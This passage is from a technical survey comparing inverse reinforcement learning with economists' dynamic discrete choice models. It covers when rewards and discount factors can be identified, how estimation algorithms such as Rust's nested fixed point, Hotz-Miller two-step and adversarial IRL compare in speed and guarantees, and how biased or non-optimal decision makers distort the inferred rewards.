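So the analyst has to know something about how the reference reward varies from state to state. Sometimes this is easy. Buying nothing, for example, presumably gives a person about the same immediate reward every week. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the analyst doesn't need to know the reward of any single action if they know, in every state, the average reward of some known mixture of actions. A company that had once assigned actions at random and recorded the rewards could get this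 average from its own data.

### Restricting the shape of the reward

Rust's study of bus engines shows how far a few plausible restrictions can go. His 90 mileage bands and two actions make 180 rewards, and the records can supply at most 90 replacement probabilities. But he assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. These assumptions leave one replacement cost and 89 running costs, which is 90 unknowns for 90 probabilities. (Kang cites the replacement cost in this model as a reward that the analyst knows in advance. Rust in fact estimated it, and could do so because he had assumed that it did not vary with mileage.)

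In principle, then, Rust could have left the running-cost curve free, given the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. With only 60 replacements in his main data, he had to assume a curve, and a straight line reduced the unknowns to two. The drawback of such a formula is that, at mileages buses rarely reach, the estimated rewards depend on its assumed shape because data are missing.

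Much of IRL instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state. A driver who cares about arriving and about not crashing, but not about turning the wheel, has a reward of this kind. Cao and colleagues show that this restriction can be tested. Choices depend only on the differences between the values of the states, so with $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n-1$ unknowns to explain $n(k-1)$ observed differences between actions. With two actions there is only one more observation than there are unknowns, but in the machine example that is enough to reject the restriction. The owner's treatment of worn machines implies that a new machine is worth 0.75 more than a worn one, while the treatment of new machines implies that it is worth 4.81 less. No reward that depends only on the state can produce both. Without a charge for replacing machines, an owner who preferred new ones would replace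 them all the time.

Where such a reward exists, the analyst can recover it up to a constant only if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Suppose that a factory alternates between day and night whatever the manager does, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1 from that of every night-time state would not affect the manager's choices, because the discounted loss from the following night cancels the day's gain. The manager's behaviour therefore cannot show whether he or she prefers days to nights. Cao and colleagues prove that the restriction is enough to identify the reward up to a constant when the states cannot be divided in this way and either transitions are certain or there are enough actions with distinct effects to cover all the possible next states.

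Adversarial IRL, a well-known method, uses the same restriction. It splits what it learns into a reward and a correction of the form $\beta h(s')-h(s)$, in the hope that the reward alone will carry over to new environments. Kang shows that even when training succeeds completely, the data determine only the log choice probabilities, as in Hotz and Miller's step. According to Kang, recovering the reward from these probabilities requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected set of states and an exact solution of the training problem. If any of these conditions fails, the reward remains ambiguous.

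### Watching the same decision maker elsewhere

Russell defined the problem in terms of behaviour in a variety of circumstances, and Cao and colleagues show that this variety helps identify the reward. If the analyst observes choices made under the same reward but with two sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, those choices usually determine the reward up to a constant, without a reference action or formula.

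In the machine example, suppose the owner has a second factory where new machines wear out only a tenth of the time, and everything else is the same. Acting on the true rewards, the owner will replace 79 per cent of worn machines there. The version with $h=3$ predicts 91 per cent, so the second log will rule it out. The only choices of $h$ that fit both factories have the same value in both states, and these only add a constant to every reward.

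The two environments must differ in the right way. If each factory has a press as well as a lathe, and only the lathe wears more slowly in the second factory, comparing the factories doesn't show how to divide the press's rewards between present and future. Cao and colleagues' exact condition is that a system of linear equations, one for each state and action, has only trivial solutions, in which the values are the same in every state.

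They also warn that a pair of environments can meet the condition so narrowly that small errors in the data cause large errors in the reward. With wear at 0.45 in the second factory, the true rewards predict 68 per cent and the version with $h=3$ predicts 70. The analyst would need roughly 1,800 decisions about worn machines for the gap to reach two standard errors. With wear at 0.1, about 50 would be enough.

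Strictly optimal decision makers reveal less about their rewards, even when observed in many environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an analyst who can choose the environments can find a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues note that the analyst can find it only up to an additive constant and a scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling every reward never changes which action is best. Under the softmax rule, doubling the rewards makes choices more consistent, but the analyst still measures rewards in units of the noise scale.

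Both methods assume that the reward is the same everywhere. This may be reasonable for one owner with two factories, but it is much less reasonable for two different owners, since one may have a customer who tolerates poor work.

A known end date can take the place of a second environment. Suppose everyone knows when the factory will close and nothing in it will have any value afterwards. In the last period, the owner weighs only immediate costs and replaces 27 per cent of worn machines and 5 per cent of new ones. These choices show that the advantage of keeping over replacing is 1 for a worn machine and 3 for a new one. One period earlier, the owner also cares about which machine will be there at the end, and replaces 64 per cent of worn machines. The analyst can use the rise from 27 to 64 per cent to work out how much more a new machine is worth than a worn one in the last period, and therefore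 that a worn machine costs 2 more to run. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires the reward to stay the same over time and the analyst to know what each state is worth at the end. The second requirement is harder to meet, since factories that close usually sell their machines.

### Finding the discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the discount factor. If it is unknown too, a log from one environment can't determine it, because the formula for $r(s,a)$ above gives rewards that fit the log for every value of $\beta$. Most applied researchers choose a plausible number. Rust could infer something about Zurcher's foresight only because he had assumed a functional form for the running costs.

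An alternative is to find something, such as the rate of wear, that changes the future but not the present reward. The owner replaces 66 per cent of worn machines in one factory and 79 per cent in the other. Since the immediate costs are identical, an owner who ignored the future would replace machines at the same rate in both. The owner must therefore look ahead.

In this example the two logs even give the number. For each state and action, let $d(s,a)$ be the log choice probability in the fast-wearing factory minus that in the slow-wearing one. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel. Let $g_n$ and $g_w$ be the amounts by which slower wear raises the value of having a new machine and a worn one. Then

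$$d(\text{new, replace})=(1-\beta)\,g_n,\qquad d(\text{worn, keep})=(1-\beta)\,g_w,\qquad d(\text{worn, replace})=g_w-\beta g_n$$

There are three equations and three unknowns, and eliminating $g_n$ and $g_w$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{d(\text{worn, keep})-d(\text{worn, replace})}{d(\text{new, replace})-d(\text{worn, replace})}=\frac{0.482+0.178}{0.556+0.178}=0.90$$

The equations are rarely this simple. In general they can have several solutions, so a restriction of this kind may leave a few possible discount factors instead of one.

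Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a condition of the same type. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor* (Abbring and Daljord, 2016), it requires a variable that affects the expected future in a particular way but leaves the "current value" of an action unchanged. This current value is a difference between two expected sums and already includes part of the future, so it is not the same as the reward. A factory manager could probably say whether dust in the air raises this month's running costs, but would find it much harder to say whether it affects the current value.

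The calculation also assumes that the owner knows how fast machines wear in each factory. An owner who looked ahead but had not noticed the slower wear would replace 66 per cent of worn machines in both, and would seem not to care about the future at all. Unknown beliefs and biases add further ambiguity that none of these restrictions removes.

### Predictions that need no normalisation

Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to identify a single reward, because every reward in the family gives the same answer to a counterfactual question. In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi and other economists examined for which counterfactuals this is true. They may include cases where the payments on the fair loan cancel, which happens whenever two plans start in the same state and end in the same state at the same time.

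An owner with a worn machine can either replace it now and again next period, or keep it now and replace it next period. Both plans end with a new machine. They are worth −5.70 and −4.70 respectively under the true rewards, and −8.70 and −7.70 under the rewards for $h=3$, so keeping the machine now is worth 1 more in both cases. This difference is Magnac and Thesmar's current value, and they proved that the data determine it even when the future value of the reference action is unknown.

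Van der Laan and colleagues extend the idea to whole policies. Two policies that start from the same states may end up in different ones, but over an infinite horizon discounting shrinks the last adjustment to the reward to zero. Every reward in the family therefore gives the same difference in value between the two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. The analyst can use the log choice probabilities in place of the true reward without having to recover it.

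The consultant's rule of always keeping new machines and always replacing worn ones is a good test of the stand-in rewards. Under it, they are −0.11 in every period with a new machine and −0.41 in every period with a worn one, which are together worth −2.03 to an owner who starts with a new machine. If the owner's choices vary because of private information, present behaviour is worth exactly 0 on the same scale, so the rule leaves the owner 2.03 worse off, as it did under the true costs. If the choices vary because of mistakes, the stand-in rewards also reproduce the gain of 2.42.

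Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can also predict what happens when some actions are ruled out. If the company forbids its staff to replace new machines, the predicted share of worn machines they replace falls from 66 to 64 per cent, whichever version of the rewards the analyst uses.

The same holds when a measure adds a known amount to a reward. A tax of 1 on each replacement, in units of the noise scale, cuts the share of worn machines replaced to 53 per cent and costs an owner who starts with a new machine 2.81, whichever member of the family the analyst uses. But if a tax doubles the price and the analyst has to infer that price from behaviour, the predicted effect depends on the member used. Doubling the true cost of 3 cuts the share to 24 per cent. With $h=3$, the inferred cost of replacement is 3 for a new machine and 6 for a worn one, and doubling these costs cuts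 the predicted share to 2 per cent.

Decisions also don't determine how much more one state is worth than another. Under the true rewards, a new machine is worth 1.86 more than a worn one. With $h=3$ the difference is 4.86, and with the reward for keeping set to zero it is −1.78, which makes the worn machine worth more. An economist can therefore calculate how much a tax costs someone who owns a new machine without assuming a particular reward function, but needs such an assumption to calculate how much that person would pay to avoid owning a worn one.

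Van der Laan and colleagues warn that predictions for new transition probabilities or a new discount factor generally need such an assumption too. IRL researchers most want to use a reward in these cases, when they move a robot to a new environment. Hotz and Miller mention that the analyst can get around the problem by observing someone else who has the same preferences and already lives under the new conditions.

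Rust's demand curve for engines comes close to needing no normalisation, since each point on it corresponds to adding a fixed sum to the price of an engine. But the price is in dollars and his rewards are in units of the preference shocks. He converted between them using the estimated replacement cost, which depends on his assumption that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. The curve also depends on the discount factor, which he had to choose.

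## How is the reward estimated, and what has each field taken from the other?

An analyst who has assumed enough to single out one reward function still has to compute it. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL both solve the MDP again for every guess at the reward. These repeated solutions take up nearly all the computation, so both fields have looked for ways to solve the MDP less often or less exactly.

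### The cost of each guess

The simplest way to solve an MDP is to apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each pass averages over every possible next state for every state and action, so the work per pass grows with the square of the number of states. With Rust's discount factor of 0.9999, cutting the error a thousandfold could take about 69,000 passes. Policy iteration, a version of Newton's method, needs only a few passes, but each one requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per state. Without shortcuts, that work grows with the cube of the number of states.

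Either method can easily handle 90 mileage bands. If Rust had also recorded each engine's oil consumption in 90 bands, the model would have 8,100 states, and a Newton step would take 729,000 times as much work. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that no algorithm can avoid it for continuous MDPs in general, although some special kinds of problem may be easier.

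The search for the reward then requires solving the MDP many times. When O'Briant ran the nested fixed point algorithm on a grid of only 25 squares, with three to five unknown rewards, it typically solved the MDP 400 to 500 times.

In 2012 Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed searching for the reward and the values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint that has to hold only at the end. They reported that this was much faster than the nested version they used for comparison. Four years later Fedor Iskhakov and colleagues, including Rust, found that the nested version had been slower because it relied on slow repeated passes. When it used Newton's method, the two approaches took about the same time.

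### Using the log to predict the future

Hotz and Miller found a way to reduce the computation by much more. The analyst needs to know how the decision maker will behave in future, and the log already contains evidence of that. The analyst can therefore use it to estimate the choice probabilities $\hat\pi$ once, then calculate what someone who keeps choosing that way can expect.

This is easiest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. With a noise scale of 1, define

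$$R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'\mid s')\,R(s',a')$$

$$E(s,a)=\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'\mid s')\big[-\log\hat\pi(a'\mid s')+E(s',a')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the expected discounted total of each feature if the decision maker takes action $a$ now and then behaves as in the log. $E$ is the expected discounted total of the future preference shocks. Neither depends on the weights, so the analyst computes both only once, and the choice probabilities become

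$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{w\cdot R(s,a)+E(s,a)\}}{\sum_b\exp\{w\cdot R(s,b)+E(s,b)\}}$$

This is an ordinary logit model, like those economists fit to one-off choices, with $R$ in place of the immediate features. The method first estimates the choice probabilities and then the weights.

In the machine owner's log of 100 periods, the owner replaced 3 of 50 new machines and 26 of 50 worn ones. Again, assume that only the replacement cost $c$ is unknown. If the owner replaces a worn machine now and goes on behaving as in the log, the discounted number of replacements is 3.31. If the owner keeps it, the number is 2.72, because the owner will probably replace it soon anyway. Replacing it now therefore adds 0.58 replacements. The known running costs and the future shocks add 2.45 to the log odds of replacing it, so the log odds are $2.45-0.58c$. For a new machine they are $0.22-0.79c$. The value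 of $c$ that best fits the owner's log is 3.98, which is also the nested fixed point algorithm's estimate.

The answers agree so closely because there are only two states, with 50 decisions in each. Rust's main data contained 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage bands, so the recorded frequency in many bands must have been zero. An analyst who took those zeros literally would conclude that Zurcher would never replace an engine at certain mileages, and would base every forecast of his future costs on that. In practice the analyst has to smooth the frequencies across similar states, and errors in the smoothing carry over to the weights.

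### Repeating the second step

In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem with a method they called nested pseudo-likelihood. After estimating the weights, the analyst computes the choice probabilities that those weights imply, replaces the original frequencies with these probabilities and estimates the weights again.

Suppose the machine owner's log covered only 20 periods and showed that the owner replaced 2 of 10 new machines and 5 of 10 worn ones. The two-step estimate of the replacement cost is 3.20. Repeating the procedure once changes the estimate to 3.11, which matches the nested fixed point estimate to two decimal places.

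Repetition works quickly because a slight departure from the best policy barely reduces the decision maker's expected reward. Small errors in the choice probabilities therefore have little effect on the values computed from them, as long as the probabilities are close to optimal for the estimated reward. Rawat and Rust rank the iterated version between the other two in speed. If it converges, it is as precise as the nested fixed point algorithm in large samples. Sanghvi and colleagues note that it converges only if the first estimate of the policy is close enough to the right one, and that fewer than ten rounds are usually enough.

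### Taking the shortcut into IRL

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, brought Hotz and Miller's method into IRL. They compared it with maximum entropy IRL on grids where a simulated traveller had to reach a target and avoid obstacles, while a wind pushed it off course 30 per cent of the time. On a 32-by-32 grid, 50 rounds took 584 seconds with maximum entropy IRL and 271 with the new method. On a 128-by-128 grid, the times were 15,062 and 3,119 seconds, a roughly fivefold difference. The new method was almost six times as fast in one test with a neural network as the reward.

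The two-step method also needed more demonstrations than maximum entropy IRL. In a harder grid, where every small region had its own reward, both methods did badly with fewer than 20 demonstrations and matched the expert with more than 60, but maximum entropy IRL was clearly better in between. With the neural network, maximum entropy IRL needed about 20 demonstrations and the two-step method about 40.

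Sanghvi and colleagues explained that these methods all maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions under a softmax policy, and differ only in the future behaviour they assume when computing action values. The nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL assume that the agent will follow the best policy for the current estimate of the reward. The two-step method assumes that the agent will keep choosing actions at the recorded frequencies. Pseudo-likelihood starts with those frequencies, then in each later round uses the policy from the previous round.

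They also measured training times, in seconds, on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and on grids of coloured objects.

| Task | States | Maximum causal entropy | Pseudo-likelihood | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Small object grid | 256 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Large object grid | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

The two-step method was 103 times as fast on the large grid. These ratios probably overstate the advantage because the maximum entropy programs in both papers solved the MDP by repeated passes. Iskhakov and colleagues raised the same objection to Su and Judd's comparison. Sharma and colleagues found that the programs' running time rose almost exponentially as the discount factor increased. Newton's method might have narrowed the gap, at least on the smaller grids.

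Which method needs the least data depends on the features. One of Sanghvi and colleagues' grids had only three features, for paths, obstacles and the goal, so seeing an expert avoid one obstacle gave information about all of them. Maximum causal entropy IRL therefore did well with few demonstrations, while the other two methods still lacked reliable choice probabilities for most squares. In the car problem, each state had its own feature, so maximum causal entropy IRL lost its advantage and all three methods needed about 400 demonstrations.

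### Sampling behaviour instead of solving for it

A robot arm has too many positions to store a value for each in a table, and usually nobody has a formula for its transition probabilities. Machine-learning researchers therefore estimate the quantities they need by letting a program act in a simulator or the real world.

Maximum entropy IRL compares the expert's feature totals with predicted totals, and computing the predictions normally requires solving the MDP. In guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, a program estimates the predicted totals from its own attempts at the task. According to Rawat and Rust, it updates its policy for only a few steps after each change in the reward, so the policy is always somewhat out of date. The method corrects for this by reweighting the attempts. If the program follows a path twice as often as the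 current reward implies, each attempt along that path counts half as much. The reward is a neural network, so the designer does not have to list the features.

Adversarial methods replace the comparison of totals with a classifier. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the program's, and trains the program to make its steps hard to distinguish from the expert's. The program learns to imitate well, but the classifier's score is a poor reward in other environments because it reflects how often the expert visited each state, which depends on the original environment's transition probabilities.

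Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine (2018), tries to separate the reward from this influence. It gives the classifier a score with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that the expert took the step, $\pi$ is the program's current policy, and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. The designer keeps $g$ as the reward and discards the shaping term, $\beta h(s')-h(s)$.

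A short calculation shows when this works. Once the program imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can only guess, so $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For a softmax decision maker with a noise scale of 1, that logarithm is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If the reward depends only on the state and each action has only one possible outcome, then

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s)+\beta V(s')-V(s)$$

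This has the form of $f$, with the true reward as $g$ and the value function as $h$. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that, when $g$ also depends only on the state, training to the optimum recovers both up to a constant. As Kang points out, the states must also be sufficiently connected.

Without these conditions the split can go wrong. If $g$ may depend on the action, $g=\log\pi$ with $h=0$ fits just as well, and that reward only reproduces the old behaviour. If outcomes are random, $f$ depends on the state that followed, while the choice probability depends only on the average over possible states, so the two generally can't match exactly. The machine owner's problem and Zurcher's fail both conditions, since replacement costs money and wear is random. In such cases economists have to add their own restriction. A study of serial fiction, for example, fixed the reward for quitting a story.

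### An ant with two disabled legs

Fu, Luo and Levine tested AIRL on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. They inferred a reward from an ant with four working legs and then disabled two legs. According to Rawat and Rust, an ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while the disabled ant learned a new, crawling gait from AIRL's reward.

But the inferred reward was far from perfect. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, a program trained on the true reward scored 320 with the disabled ant. Programs trained on inferred rewards scored 130 with AIRL, 156 with a later method called f-IRL and 188 with Zeng and colleagues' own method. The program trained on the reward from IQ-Learn, which estimates action values directly and derives the reward from them, scored about −1. Each method had only one demonstration. On ordinary imitation tasks, where the body stayed the same, Zeng and colleagues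 could not get AIRL to perform well even after a lot of tuning.

### Improving the policy and the reward together

Zeng and colleagues' method also avoids solving the MDP for each guess of the reward. It alternates between improving the policy by one step for the current reward and changing the reward by one step in the direction that raises the likelihood. Guided cost learning takes the same shortcut, but an out-of-date policy can cause the reward to be changed in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues proved that in their method the policy catches up quickly enough that this does not affect the final result.

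The guarantee covers a finite number of rounds. Apart from any error in the estimated action values, the average distance between the working policy and the best one for the current reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the analyst knows the reward of one reference action, the method converges to the maximum likelihood estimate. With a neural network, it is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, and other rewards may fit better.

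The constants in the proof grow with the number of states and actions, so the evidence for using the method on large problems comes from experiments. Given five demonstrations of each of five simulated robots, the method scored highest on four. For a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 3,290, compared with 3,531 for the expert and 103 for behavioural cloning. The method assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities or can sample from them.

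O'Briant applied a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, an older IRL method, to an economist's problem. Her simulated decision makers faced preference shocks instead of random gusts of wind. She compared the method with the nested fixed point algorithm, running 20 trials for each of several settings.

With three unknown rewards and 100 recorded decisions, the IRL method solved the MDP 20 times on average and took 2 seconds, while the nested fixed point algorithm solved it 406 times and took 55 seconds. The IRL method's speed advantage shrank as the data grew. With 1,000 decisions, it took 31 seconds and the nested fixed point algorithm took 55 seconds. With five unknown rewards, the IRL method took between 27 and 385 seconds on average, depending on the amount of data, and the nested fixed point algorithm took between 50 and 64 seconds.

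O'Briant calls the IRL method slightly less accurate than the nested fixed point algorithm. This is fair for the larger samples, but with four unknown rewards and 100 decisions, the IRL method's average estimate of a reward whose true value was 1 was 0.41, compared with 0.80 for the nested fixed point algorithm. She recommends the IRL method when there are many parameters, partly because the accuracy gap narrowed as she added parameters. Her timings don't support that advice, since the five-parameter problem is the one where the IRL method was not consistently faster.

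### Learning values from recorded transitions

Economists have borrowed most from reinforcement learning's methods for estimating values. A program that learns by temporal differences adjusts its estimate of the current state's value towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that actually followed. It therefore does not need the probabilities of the possible next states.

Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) use this in the two-step method. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the first step approximates $R$ and $E$ by weighted sums of simple functions of the state and action, and fits the weights to recorded transitions. An analyst can therefore use continuous state variables without dividing them into bands or modeling how they change. The second step is the same logit as before.

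The fitting needs some care, as the machine example shows. After the owner keeps a new machine, the next state is worth −7.28 or −9.14 with equal probability. Even an analyst who knows these values exactly will find that each recorded outcome differs from the average by 0.84 after discounting. Choosing values to make the squared differences as small as possible would pull the two values together and make worn machines look better than they are. In general,

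$$\text{squared temporal difference} = \text{squared Bellman error} + \beta^2\times\text{variance of the next value}$$

on average, and the analyst wants to minimise only the Bellman error. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid the problem by requiring the differences to be uncorrelated with the functions in the approximation, instead of making them small.

GLADIUS, a method by Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain (2025), trains one neural network to estimate the action values and another to estimate the average value of the next state. It uses the second network to calculate the variance term and subtract it. The reward is then the action value minus the discounted average from the second network. The analyst still has to fix the reward of a reference action, but does not have to estimate the choice probabilities first. Rawat and Rust report that the method's error falls in proportion to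 the number of training rounds and the number of observations, provided the networks can represent the true values.

An older economic method estimates future values by simulating many possible futures from each state and action and averaging the results. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, point out that it uses each simulated path to update only the value of the path's starting point. Their version updates the value of every state and action along the path. It also looks only one or a few steps ahead and uses its current estimate for the value of what follows, so the paths can be up to ten times shorter. In tests on machine replacement and food purchases, including one with about 5.77 million states, it was 6 to 14 times as fast as the older method, and up to 70 times as fast when the discount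 factor was close to 1.

Other economists keep the full model but stop solving it exactly. Yao Luo and Peijun Sang (2024) approximate the action values with a flexible function, and choose it together with the reward to maximise the likelihood minus a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrite the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop. According to Rawat and Rust, Oğuz and Bray report speed gains of up to a thousandfold and can use a neural network as the reward.

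### Which estimates come with standard errors?

The nested fixed point algorithm uses maximum likelihood, so its standard errors are valid in large samples if the model is right. The same is true of pseudo-likelihood, and of the two-step method once the analyst allows for errors in the first step. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a third step that makes their estimate insensitive to small errors in $R$ and $E$. They concede that full maximum likelihood is more precise when the analyst knows the form of the transition probabilities, but argue that it loses this advantage as the transition model becomes more flexible.

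Van der Laan and colleagues note that flexible IRL methods generally offer no such guarantee. Neural networks smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, which introduces bias. This bias may not matter in robotics, but it can easily be as large as the sampling error that a confidence interval is supposed to describe.

Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of it by debiasing. The log choice probabilities can stand in for the unobserved reward, so many questions about the reward can be answered from choice and transition probabilities, which the analyst can estimate with any good machine-learning method. The estimator then adds a correction based on the remaining prediction errors, with more weight on those that affect the answer most. Its error falls with the square root of the number of recorded histories, so four times as many histories halve it. Its confidence intervals are valid in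 large samples.

This works for the value of a given policy, for the effect of removing some actions and for rewards that a normalisation identifies. The reward can have any shape, but the analyst must know the discount factor, the decision maker must follow the softmax rule, and every action must have some chance of occurring in every state. The initial estimates also have to improve quickly enough as data accumulate.

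Adversarial methods may also be able to provide standard errors. Tetsuya Kaji, Elena Manresa and Guillaume Pouliot (2023) studied an estimator that adjusts an economic model until a classifier can't distinguish its simulated data from real data. Rawat and Rust report that the estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples when the economic model is correct. That result applies to models with a limited number of parameters, so it doesn't provide standard errors for a reward learned by a neural network.

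The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it needs to know about transitions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Known or estimated probabilities | Standard errors |
| Two-step, pseudo-likelihood | Known or estimated probabilities | Standard errors |
| Guided cost learning | A place to try out policies | None for the reward's margin of error |
| AIRL | A place to try out policies | Recovery of the reward under strict conditions |
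| Zeng and colleagues | Known probabilities or a simulator | Convergence in a finite number of rounds |
| Adusumilli and Eckardt | Recorded transitions | Standard errors |
| GLADIUS | Recorded transitions | Convergence rate |
| van der Laan and colleagues | Flexible estimates from recorded transitions | Confidence intervals |

### What "model-free" methods still assume

Machine-learning researchers call a method model-free if it doesn't need an explicit formula or estimate for the transition probabilities. GAIL and AIRL are model-free because the program can try out its policy and see what happens, which requires a simulator or a real environment. Adusumilli and Eckardt's method and GLADIUS are also model-free, but they need only a log of past behavior, so an economist who has neither a simulator nor a real environment to experiment in can still use them.

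But when a method uses recorded transitions in place of the decision maker's expectations, it assumes that the decision maker expected what the records show on average. Rawat and Rust point out that this is rational expectations again, although no formula states it. Suppose the machine owner believes that new machines wear out half the time, when they actually wear out a tenth of the time. The owner will still replace 66 per cent of worn machines and 10 per cent of new ones. An analyst who knows that a new machine costs nothing to run, and who relies on the recorded transitions, will infer that a replacement costs 2.33 and a worn machine costs 1.33 a period, when the true costs are 3 and 2. Neither more data nor a better neural network would correct this error.

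The log must also cover the relevant transitions. Rawat and Rust note that GAIL and IQ-Learn check the Bellman equation only where the expert went, so the action values elsewhere can be almost anything.

Avoiding a transition model also helps only with estimating the reward. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment still requires the new transition probabilities.

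## What if the decisions do not come from an optimal policy?

Rust took up this question in *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality* (1992). Under the principle, whatever the first decision was, the later decisions must be the best available from the resulting state. The machine owner would violate it by planning in March to replace a worn machine in April, then putting it off again in April for no new reason.

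Decisions alone can't show whether they came from an optimal policy, because a reward equal to the log of the choice probability makes any pattern of choices optimal. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, admits that he and his colleagues have become so good at finding preferences to fit behaviour that it is no longer clear what would count as a bad decision. He thinks a theory with this much freedom explains nothing. Tang (2009), in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes*, found that a dynamic model with two actions is untestable if the analyst assumes no functional form.

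An analyst who knows the reward can test whether decisions are optimal. Sungjin Cho and Rust studied a car rental company, assuming that it wanted profit. Their model predicted that the company would earn more by keeping its cars longer and renting out the older ones at a discount. The company tried this in a controlled experiment, and profits rose by even more than predicted, but it then returned to its old policy. Rust's possible explanation is that a conglomerate bought the company soon afterwards, and the managers, fearing for their jobs, would have had trouble convincing their new superiors that older cars would not hurt the company's reputation. If the managers cared most about keeping their jobs, the old policy may have been optimal for them even though it was bad for profits.

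### What the assumption contains

An analyst who treats a log of decisions as optimal assumes that the reward stays the same and that the decision maker discounts it at a constant rate. The analyst also assumes that the decision maker's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, that the decision maker plans correctly, and that the decision maker sees the whole state and the log records it. If the log pools several people, the analyst assumes that they all share one reward.

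We can make these assumptions fail one at a time in the machine example. The true cost of a replacement is 3, a worn machine costs 2 a period to run, and the owner has preference shocks with a noise scale of 1. The analyst knows that a new machine costs nothing to run, that a replacement costs the same in both states and that half of all new machines wear out each period. The analyst infers the two costs from a very long log, assuming that the owner is optimal with a discount factor of 0.9.

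| The owner | New machines replaced | Worn machines replaced | Inferred cost of replacement | Inferred cost of a worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is optimal | 10% | 66% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Gives everything after this period half its proper weight | 7% | 46% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Believes that only a tenth of new machines wear out | 6% | 79% | 3.93 | 2.93 |
| Mistakes one machine in five for the other kind | 21% | 55% | 1.72 | 1.07 |
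| Looks no further than this period | 5% | 27% | 3.78 | 1.22 |
| Is really two owners, with replacement costs of 1 and 5 | 19% | 62% | 1.99 | 1.41 |

The inferred costs in every row reproduce the owner's choices exactly, so the analyst cannot tell from the log that anything is wrong. The second owner has a present bias but expects to be free of it from the next period on. This owner puts off replacements, so the analyst concludes that worn machines are only a minor nuisance. The last row does not describe either owner or their average.

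Rewards also change, sometimes because of the public policy that an economist wants to evaluate. Only 69 per cent of the American families eligible for a welfare programme called Aid to Families with Dependent Children took part in it, and Robert Moffitt showed in 1983 that stigma could explain this. Economists can include stigma in the reward as a penalty for claiming, but a government can increase the stigma by portraying claimants as cheats. After the Reagan administration audited people on disability benefits en masse, new applications fell dramatically. Rust writes that his models can account for the full drop only if the stigma grew. A reward estimated from data before the audits would then have been wrong for the period after them.

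An analyst can easily mistake a person's false beliefs for preferences. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes that this person knew the opening hours will infer that the person likes walking. They also mention people who keep forgetting their passwords and would therefore seem to enjoy resetting them.

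The analyst can also be wrong about which actions were possible. Someone who never takes an action may dislike it or be unable to take it. Some movements may also not be decisions. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values, but a program that classifies it as an action assumes that it is.

Long plans make rewards harder to infer because a badly wrong reward can still predict nearly every action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An analyst who thinks this person likes boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the actions correctly. An analyst who understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer of them.

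### A mistake or an odd preference?

Could the analyst infer the owner's mistakes from the log along with the reward? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They use the word planner for whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's biases. The analyst sees a policy $\pi$ and wants a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that

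$$p(R)=\pi$$

Every reward fits every policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner, because the planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Observing the person more, or in more environments, doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows the person's entire policy.

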